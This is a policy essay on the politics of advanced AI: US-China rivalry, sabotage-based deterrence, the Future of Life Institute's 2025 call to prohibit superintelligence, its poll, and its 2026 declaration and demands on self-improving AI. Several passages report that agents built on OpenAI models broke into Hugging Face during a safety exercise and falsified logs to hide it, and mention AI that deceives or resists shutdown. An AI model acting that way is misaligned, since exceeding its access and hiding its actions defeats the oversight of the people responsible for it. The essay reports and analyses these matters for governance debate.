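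The lead may also be hard to keep. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the finished model from an American lab and start improving it at once, which would erase years of advantage. His argument is also hard to reconcile with a public Manhattan Project, because he thought China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and few things would alert it faster than a vote in Congress to fund a race. Two years later, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

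Tegmark wanted safety standards to apply to the development of AGI as well as its use, because a government that built AGI in a sealed laboratory to study its risks would already have created the dangerous system. A government might hope to avoid the choice this way, since studying AGI before anyone used it could provide the hard evidence about risk that both sides lack.

### Deterrence as a third position

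In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected both the race and the hope that states would hold back by choice. They argued that a state which saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance would sabotage the rival's project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought an American Manhattan Project would invite such attacks because its huge data centres would be easy to find. Aschenbrenner had similarly written that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable each other's AI clusters before anyone pulled too far ahead.

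Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to keep competing by making more chips at home and using AI in its armed forces. They also wanted it to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists. They opposed only an attempt to gain a permanent lead over all rivals.

Deterrence has one large advantage over Tegmark's plan because it doesn't require China to share anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose the risk is 5% and racing alone has a payoff of 0.5, but the rival has an 80% chance of wrecking the project, which would leave its owner with a payoff of −0.2. The state that races alone can then expect 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.06. This is slightly worse than abstaining, so the state has no reason to start even though it thinks AGI is fairly safe.

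The main weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that saboteurs have to know what to attack and when. A warhead is easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce a dominant system looks much like one that will produce a better chatbot. A state could start a war by attacking a commercial product, or wait until it was too late to stop a dominant system, particularly if the system was already improving itself. States would need to know almost as much about each other's projects as treaty inspectors would, but without agreed rules about what to look for. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested more transparency, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Deterrence could give states time to reach an agreement, but on its own it leaves peace dependent on how well they can spy on each other's data centres.

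### Trump, Xi and the dialogue on "super intelligence"

In 2026 the United States competed with China on AI while holding limited talks with it. Trump, whose administration now calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful handling. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as The Daily Jagran reports. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced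 chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

This is close to the entente strategy in its treatment of chips, though Trump showed little interest in Amodei's coalition of democracies, and it is far from what FLI wants. But at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* has both governments' accounts). In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little had followed.

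In September, Xi spent three days in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They scheduled the next round of talks for November. They couldn't fully agree on a name. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

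The agenda is closer to Tegmark's concerns than Trump's speeches are. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also listed uncontrollable autonomous agents among the possible topics. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence that an AGI would take over permanently.

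An incident channel would warn each state only after something had gone wrong, and it would not be verification because neither state has promised to abstain from anything. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The talks might still change how the two governments judge the risk. If American and Chinese officials examined the same accidents and both concluded that AGI was much more dangerous than they had thought, each might independently lose its reason to race. But they might equally conclude that better software would have prevented the accidents.

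In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent. The agreement fits Tegmark's view that states will accept limits out of self-interest; he wrote in 2024 that military leaders do not want to lose control of their own weapons. But it limits how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build AGI. Bessent said that competition between them would not affect the agreement. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the dispute over chips remains unresolved, and the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

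## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI also took its case to the Trump administration. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing to set the direction of federal policy. FLI's policy director, Brakel, writes in *The White House AI Action Plan* that more than 8,000 people and organizations responded.

In March, Van Beek (2025) wrote FLI's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, which called first for a moratorium on future AI systems "with the potential to escape human control", including those that could improve or copy themselves. Van Beek had spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Republican leader in the Senate, and he wrote with a Republican president in mind. He presented the moratorium as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an AI or a rival authority. He also wanted a ban on models capable of superhuman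 persuasion and an off-switch in every advanced system. The switch would halt the system automatically if it misbehaved, and only a person could reset it.

FLI was therefore already asking for a halt seven months before its public call for one. Van Beek did not say how long the moratorium should last or what should end it, only that it would allow time to develop safeguards. In one respect, his moratorium was broader than the ban on superintelligence that FLI called for in October. It would cover a model that could escape control by copying itself onto other people's computers and running there, even if the model were no cleverer than a competent programmer.

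The plan the White House published in July mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Tegmark praised the omission in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the plan. Ball replied that the drafters had avoided the terms because it was hard to know whether people meant the same thing by them, according to debate host Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

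### What the statement would prohibit

On 22 October 2025 FLI launched a public appeal, the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) announced the launch for FLI in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The copy on FLI's website is dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October date.

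The Future of Life Institute explained in the preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people who privately shared that view would learn that others did too. Tegmark stated the purpose more bluntly in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, saying that he wanted to stigmatize the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in".

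FLI was inconsistent about what it wanted to prohibit. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release requires only "most". An AI that beat everyone at 60 of 100 kinds of intellectual work and was hopeless at the other 40 would meet only the press release's definition. The preamble is a better guide because people read it before signing.

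The prohibition applies to development, so a company that trained a superintelligence and never released it would still violate it. But a developer may not know in advance what a training run will produce. The blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, reads it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. On that reading, companies could go on building ordinary AI until they came close. One of Zvi's readers, who had also signed, thought this would stop them too late. The reader argued that anyone who built an AGI as capable as a person would only need to add hardware to make it think faster or run many copies. Another reader agreed, but doubted that enough people would sign a call to stop AGI as well.

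The signatories disagreed about whether they had asked for a ban. In the press release, Stuart Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of New South Wales who also signed, described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Russell's reading fits the statement's demand for scientific consensus. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until it has shown that the design is safe, and nobody calls that a ban on airliners. But the statement also requires public support, which an airliner manufacturer doesn't need. If every scientist agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely and most people still opposed it, the prohibition would stay in place, so the statement goes beyond a safety requirement. For now the two readings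 have the same effect, because no developer can meet either condition.

### Who would decide that the conditions are met

FLI did not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how many must agree, or how much risk they could accept. If 85 of 100 experts thought a project was safe and 15 expected it to end in disaster, that would count as broad consensus in most fields, but few people would board a plane that 15 of 100 engineers expected to crash. Tegmark's model is the limit on meltdown risk for nuclear reactors, which he gave as one in a million per year in 2024 but as one in 10,000 in his debate with Ball.

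The wording also sets a strict condition, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not only that it can be. They would have to judge the people building it as well as the method. A sound method would not be enough if the company using it had a record of neglecting safety.

Public buy-in is even harder to assess. FLI did not specify whether it meant the American public or the world's, or whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would establish buy-in. A signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everybody would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. That is a good reason to ask the whole world, but doing so would make the condition very hard to meet.

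A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none has, since technologies usually spread without anyone asking the public first. But people could choose not to buy a cellphone, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control.

### Who signed, and who did not

FLI recruited signatories from well beyond AI research this time. The scientists included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. The signatories from politics and national security included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. Castanet reported that FLI had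 included them to appeal to Trump's supporters. The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Vatican's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Other signatories included the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry.

Tegmark told Ball that these people had signed for different reasons. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while Bannon feared that superintelligence would make American workers dependent on handouts. Some of the religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, or objected to atheists building a new god. This breadth made the statement politically striking, but a scientific finding that superintelligence was safe would satisfy only some of the coalition, since Bannon's worry would remain even if everyone agreed that it was under perfect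 control.

Nearly all the signatures came in the first ten days. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, counted more than 700 names on 22 October, and FLI announced more than 15,000 later that day. Around the end of the month, FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at "almost 65,000", slightly below the figure in its headline. In July 2026 FLI listed 71,390 signatures, of which the campaign group Ekō had collected 5,000 through the same petition. That is more than twice as many as FLI now shows for its 2023 letter.

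The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign the 2025 call. Tegmark told Castanet that he had written to all of them without expecting them to sign, because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom". Altman and Amodei had both signed the milder 2023 statement on extinction risk. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this time, although Van Beek had described him in March as one of FLI's external advisers. However, FLI counted researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

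### The poll

FLI released a poll alongside the statement as evidence that the public buy-in the statement demanded did not exist. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the most skilled people at virtually everything. They also rated lists of benefits and risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results.

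| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Development should wait until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Development should go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% that FLI publicized is the sum of the first two figures for superhuman AI. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives both figures. In the press release, Hardin described everyone in the 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, but almost half of them wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI.

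FLI interpreted another figure more loosely. Only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people with ambiguous views, people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, who may well have thought they were endorsing what companies already do. A safer conclusion is that about one American in six supported development on roughly the present terms, which is still very few.

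The wording probably raised support for waiting. Few people will tell a pollster that a dangerous technology should go ahead before anyone knows it is safe, and the option to wait listed no drawbacks, such as delayed cures or a Chinese lead. Respondents also read that "many AI researchers" think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within weeks or months, but not that other researchers doubt this. In other ways the poll was fair. Respondents rated six benefits of superhuman AI as well as six risks, and 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, about as many as thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

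A better reason for caution is that many respondents seem to have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, even when the policies were hard to reconcile. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, but the third most popular approach was regulating AI like software, which is roughly how America treats it now. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development.

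Bryson Gillette also found that 72% of people who knew most about AI's current abilities opposed developing superhuman AI on present terms, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But two of the facts counted in the knowledge score were that AI can already deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who believe both are likely to be worried about AI, so the score partly measures worry as well as knowledge.

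The figures suggest that FLI's second condition, public buy-in, could be met if scientists reached a consensus on safety, though perhaps only with a narrow majority. If everyone who wanted to wait for proof then accepted superhuman AI, they and the 16% who already accepted it would make up 50% of adults, or 66% if the ambiguous group joined them. The 30% who said "never" would still be opposed.

Independent polls show general concern about AI more clearly than support for a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute cites three from the spring of 2025. Quinnipiac University found that 69% of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would use it responsibly. But YouGov found that only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that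 Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though an off switch is much easier to support than a prohibition.

None of these findings is about banning superintelligence, so only FLI's poll supports the 64% figure. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland used a more demanding method to ask 1,202 adults about autonomous weapons. Respondents read the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had checked, and 74% then favoured working towards a treaty to ban such weapons. People can therefore support prohibiting a technology even after reading good arguments against it. However, a weapon that kills without a human decision has fewer attractions than a machine that might cure diseases,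 and nobody appears to have tested support for a ban on superintelligence in this way.

### Can a law ban something undefined?

Ball, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, became the statement's best-known critic. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. But Ball wants governments mostly to respond to harm as it appears.

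Ball's first complaint was that lawmakers would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban things people want. He imagined a "GPT-7" that solves old problems in mathematics, speeds up science and surpasses everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and saw no reason it should be dangerous. FLI's definition might not cover such a system, which could still be worse than people at many things, but nervous lawmakers could easily draft a broader definition.

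Tegmark answered that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that people had agreed child labour should be illegal before anyone settled who counted as a child, and that this agreement created the political will to work out the details. This is a fair defence of a petition, but it leaves open whether anyone can write the law, which several groups have since tried to do.

Tegmark also argued that a law need not define superintelligence. A company would have to show independent experts that its system would not, for example, help terrorists make a bioweapon or overthrow the government, much as drug companies have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where the FDA had refused to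 approve it, so the true history supports his argument better than his version does.

Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. He had a point, because a drug company develops a medicine before asking for permission to sell it, whereas the statement forbids development itself. Tegmark's comparison with reactors fits the statement better, since a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before building one. But engineers can base that calculation on well-understood physics and earlier reactors, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence.

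Ball also feared that the regulator would consider more than catastrophic risks. A general-purpose system affects almost every trade, so threatened industries and unions could use the approval process to block a safe product that might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed starting with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. Some signatories of his statement would want to require much more.

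Neither man persuaded the other, largely because they disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people far below 1%. Tegmark put the chance of people losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if governments did not regulate it. Ball preferred to rely on damages awarded by courts and standards based on experience, but he conceded that lawsuits work badly for the largest harms. Tegmark objected that if humanity were extinct, there would be no one left to compensate.

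### The danger of a single authorized builder

Ball's most serious objection was that a ban could concentrate power. He argued that scientists cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If building it were illegal for everyone else, some authorized institution would have to do it, and a worldwide ban would probably put a group of governments in charge. Governments that already have armies and police would then also control the most powerful technology ever made. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. In the debate he said his main nightmare was tyranny, more than losing to China.

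An exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, showed how much Ball's objection depended on the conditions for lifting the ban. According to Zvi, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed that FLI had added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent, because a conditional ban requires somebody to produce the evidence that would end it, while a permanent ban doesn't require anyone to build anything.

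The blogger Scott Alexander asked why Ball's imagined institution would be worse than doing nothing. Zvi thought Ball had left people only two choices, a race or a world authority with unchecked power. He also reported another reply, that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. That is true of ordinary products, which many companies can test separately, but it is less reassuring for superintelligence. If a single test could be catastrophic, governments would want very few places to run one.

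FLI's supporters could avoid the problem if researchers could establish safety without a full-scale system, through mathematical proofs or experiments on weaker models. Scientists would then have to agree that the results applied to a much more capable system, which may be the hardest point to settle. Ball was right that FLI set a condition that depends on evidence without saying who may gather it. But this does not show that it would be better to let several competing companies find out by building superintelligence.

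### Lost benefits, outlaws and hype

Three days after the launch, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) made a more hostile case. Its author believes that people have a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children", but most of the essay's arguments are practical. It says that companies ignored the 2023 letter and that investors and armies now have even more at stake. It also argues that if the West stopped, China, rogue states and criminals would carry on, and that only a "good" superintelligence could protect people from a bad one.

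The fear of criminals is hard to reconcile with the essay's own account of technology giants spending billions on the work. A drug cartel could not easily match that spending in secret. China is a more serious problem, and the answer depends on how Chinese leaders judge the danger. The argument about defence assumes that somebody knows how to make a superintelligence good. If scientists agreed that somebody knew how, FLI's first condition would be met, so the real disagreement is over whether to start before anyone knows.

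Tegmark responded to the concern about lost benefits as FLI had before, saying that tools such as AlphaFold could provide much of what people want. He added that building superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than rushing to build it in three. That delay is a reasonable trade for most people if his estimate of the danger is even roughly right, but on Ball's estimate it would mean giving up 17 years of discoveries to avoid a very small risk.

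Other critics worried that such letters advertise the companies they attack. Castanet noted that AI developers sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which helps sales. It added that mathematicians had recently ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for claiming that ChatGPT had solved problems when it had found the answers online. Tegmark accepted that much was overhyped but said AI had still advanced faster than most people predicted. In Asia Times, Williams argued that, regardless of the marketing, superintelligence was a strategic goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

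Anyone who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype has little reason to fear a ban on it. Zvi made this point about Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter while doubting that even AGI would arrive soon. If Krishnan is right about the timing, a narrow ban would for years leave companies free to build almost everything they could. A call for prohibition does take the companies' ambitions seriously, though, which some investors may find encouraging.

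## The demands of 2026: licensing, criminal liability and a halt to self-improving AI

In 2026 FLI also asked for rules on the AI products people were already using, which a prohibition on superintelligence would not have covered. In late January it brought trade unionists, church leaders, progressive campaigners and conservative commentators to New Orleans to ratify a list of principles, and on 4 March it published the result as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

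### Thirty-three principles

The declaration groups 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood and human relationships, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. The prohibition of 2025 appears under the first theme with both its conditions. Two neighbouring principles would apply well before anyone neared superintelligence. One would bar developers from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The other would require an independent review before highly autonomous systems were developed, unless it was obvious that people could control them.

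Many of the other principles concern chatbots, privacy, monopolies and children. Companies would have to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for known harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. The principle doesn't mention testing whether a system could escape its maker's control. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for a prohibited product aimed at children or for a system that caused catastrophic harm.

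The 2026 demands reuse some of the Asilomar principles. In 2017, Failure Transparency meant that if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. The 2026 version keeps the name and adds "as well as who is responsible". Most of the Asilomar principles didn't specify who should act, whereas several of the new ones name companies, developers or executives. Others are still vague, such as the principle that AI development should prioritize "creating authentic value", which a company could hardly ever break.

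### From researchers and executives to unions and churches

At Asilomar, company leaders had debated the principles alongside AI researchers and academics. For New Orleans, FLI deliberately left out industry figures such as Altman and Musk, and invited unions, religious groups and other civil-society organizations. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* attributes this explanation to Emilia Javorsky of FLI. Musk had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

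*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies among the organizations supporting the declaration. Bannon, Beck and Rice, who had signed the 2025 statement, also endorsed it, as did the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate Ralph Nader. FLI named few AI researchers at the launch, but they included Bengio and Russell, who had also backed the 2017 principles. By November the declaration's website listed 908 people and 313 organizations. The people included at least one from the AI industry, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

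These groups want different things. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and published its own statement alongside them. It wants stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, and it rejects the idea that universal AI adoption is inevitable. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and families. The principles against monopolies and bailouts should appeal most to the progressives, and those on shutdown and superintelligence to the researchers.

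A list of 33 items can include all of these aims, and a church that cares mainly about children loses little by also endorsing an off switch. A bill would be harder to agree on, because its drafters would have to decide which of these aims to drop. Still, the coalition partly addresses Blue and Hogan's complaint that people whom AI might harm had almost no part in writing the Asilomar principles.

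### Objections to the alliance

Some on the left distrust alliances of this kind. In March, Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, criticized Humans First, a separate advocacy group in which left-wing organizers work with Trump supporters. The newsletter argued that Democrats' votes help such groups pass laws, but that Republican officials then decide how to apply them. For example, a law to keep children away from companion chatbots could require every adult to upload identity documents, and hackers have already stolen such data.

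The objection also applies to FLI. Five days after the launch, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Van Beek, who had written FLI's advice to the White House, also joined Bannon and Humans First in an open letter asking Trump to order safety tests of the most advanced models.

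Neither Florida project depends on identity checks, and the declaration includes principles on free speech and personal data. But it doesn't address how a company should find out that a user is a child, and its supporters are likely to disagree about that. FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, treats the breadth of its support as a strength. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which people such as Bannon and Nader were fighting for the same thing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the declaration is partisan, but it doesn't help someone who supports the aim and is afraid of the officials who would carry it out.

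A coalition this broad may also end up neglecting superintelligence. In research cited by the Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Legislators could satisfy most of the coalition with laws on children and jobs, and postpone its other demands.

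The results of FLI's own poll were more encouraging. In February, FLI asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements, according to its *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). Eighty percent chose human control with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated development. On superintelligence, 69% wanted a prohibition until somebody proved it safe. The two findings are compatible, because a voter can agree with a ban when a pollster suggests it and still care much more about losing a job.

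### The break-in at Hugging Face

FLI's demands became more urgent after AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that AI companies' products were "escaping containment and committing crimes", and that such incidents showed nobody could trust the companies to regulate themselves. Because the hack happened during a test, it also supports FLI's demand for controls that apply before release.

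### Two statements in September

The incident was still on people's minds when the United Nations General Assembly opened in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Led by Finland and Norway, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 24 September, Aguirre replied that the speeches were welcome but governments needed practical measures, and wrote that companies had "already lost control of their products". The Hugging Face hack is an example, but one failed test is weak evidence about AI products in general.

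Four days later, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint appeal from heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies*. He asked for less than Aguirre had on some points and added two demands.

| Subject | Declaration, March | Aguirre, 24 September | Brakel, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Independent review of highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control | A licence, which requires a guarantee that the system is controllable and safe | Independent, binding oversight; no mention of licences |
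| Before release | Tests of chatbots for known harms | A licence on the same terms | On-site inspectors, as a first step |
| Company liability | For defects, false claims about capabilities and poor safety controls | For AI companies in general | No government shield against it |
| Executives | Criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children | Criminal liability for significant harm | No mention |
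| Self-improving AI | No designs that allow AI to improve itself autonomously | A halt to development | Immediate limits on use, until research has made it safe |
| Means of enforcement | Independent standards and the courts | Exclusion from national markets | Pressure on companies; hardware to verify a later international deal |

Aguirre's licensing demand is the strictest item in the table. Before development there is no system to test, so a company could offer only a plan stating, for example, how much compute it would use and which results would make it stop. A guarantee of safety would have to come from theory, and no existing theory can guarantee how an advanced system will behave. Taken literally, the demand would ban every advanced system until such a theory exists. Aguirre's 2025 scheme was more practical because it required only an approved plan before training, left the guarantee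 until release, and exempted weak systems. He may still want those distinctions, since his four demands took up only a few lines.

The threshold for prosecuting executives also fell between March and September, from catastrophic harm in the declaration to significant harm in Aguirre's wording. If a medical chatbot's bad advice injured 300 people, most people would call the harm significant, but few would call it catastrophic. The company's executives would probably not face prosecution under the declaration, but they could under Aguirre's wording. A low threshold would make executives more careful, but without a test of fault it could also punish someone who had taken every reasonable precaution.

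Exclusion from markets matters most to countries that have no leading AI company. Norway can't license what a company develops in California, but it can refuse to let the company sell in Norway. The threat would be serious from the European Union but much weaker from one small country, whose customers might lose more than the company would. Market access would also have to depend on how companies behave in their own laboratories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules which apply only on public release do not cover the risks of automating AI research, since a company can automate its research with models it never sells.

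Brakel's demand on self-improvement was milder than Aguirre's. He wanted countries to press companies to limit its use until researchers had made it safe, whereas Aguirre wanted every country to enforce a halt and gave no condition for ending it. Brakel was endorsing a proposal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and may have kept to its terms, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a dispute inside FLI.

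Alongside those limits, Brakel wanted governments to invest now in hardware verification, which is technology that lets an outsider check how somebody is using AI chips. The United States and China could one day use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement. He mentioned the liability shield because Altman and Amodei had just proposed on-site inspectors for their companies. If a government's inspectors approve a system that later hurts someone, the company will want to argue that it did everything the government required, and a liability shield would write that defence into law. Brakel wanted inspections, but also wanted victims to keep the right to sue.

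### A halt to work that is already happening

A halt to recursive self-improvement is narrower than a ban on superintelligence because it rules out only one way of making AI more capable. Companies could keep selling their models and improving them through human research, and in principle they could reach superintelligence that way, though more slowly. The halt would also change how engineers work as soon as it took effect, whereas a ban on superintelligence might not affect any company until it came close to building one.

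The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives some evidence that the process has begun. It reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that its model Claude writes over 90% of its code, and that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found evidence that AI had nearly doubled the pace of development at the company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also says that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, which was not true a year earlier.

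But AI can write a high share of the code without running the research, because people may still choose the questions, interpret the results and decide what to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes research assistance from autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems produce, test and apply one improvement after another with little human direction. It regards autonomous self-improvement as uncertain.

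*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a way to tell when AI's help with AI research becomes runaway self-improvement. Each improvement in AI makes research more productive, but further progress also gets harder. The paper combines the two effects in a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a spreading disease. As an invented example, suppose better AI raises research productivity by 10%. If each further gain is 0.8 times the last, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they total at most 50 percentage points (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each is 1.2 times the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

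On this account, the critical point does not depend on how intelligent the AI is, so a runaway could in theory start with systems far below superintelligence. That supports FLI's call for a separate halt. But a near-doubling of speed doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the critical point, because a company can double its speed once and then stay there. Some steps are also hard to speed up, such as making better chips, an example given in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The paper
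 concludes that self-improvement is too poorly understood to predict its role in reaching superintelligence.

FLI's claim that "experts agree" self-improvement will rapidly create uncontrollable systems is therefore too strong. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that nobody even has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. Ignorance can be a good reason for a halt, especially if the process would be hard to stop once it started. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is also unsure how much acceleration to expect, but it prefers preparatory measures and worries about poorly reasoned policies such as broad bans.

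### Where coding assistance ends

If an engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to fix a fault in a program that loads data, most people would call that ordinary coding. If she asks it to invent 200 new training methods, test them overnight and use the best one to train its successor, most would call it self-improvement. A request to make each experiment 20% cheaper falls between the two. The tool and the kind of code are the same in all three cases, so to distinguish them an inspector would have to know what the code was for and how much the engineer decided herself.

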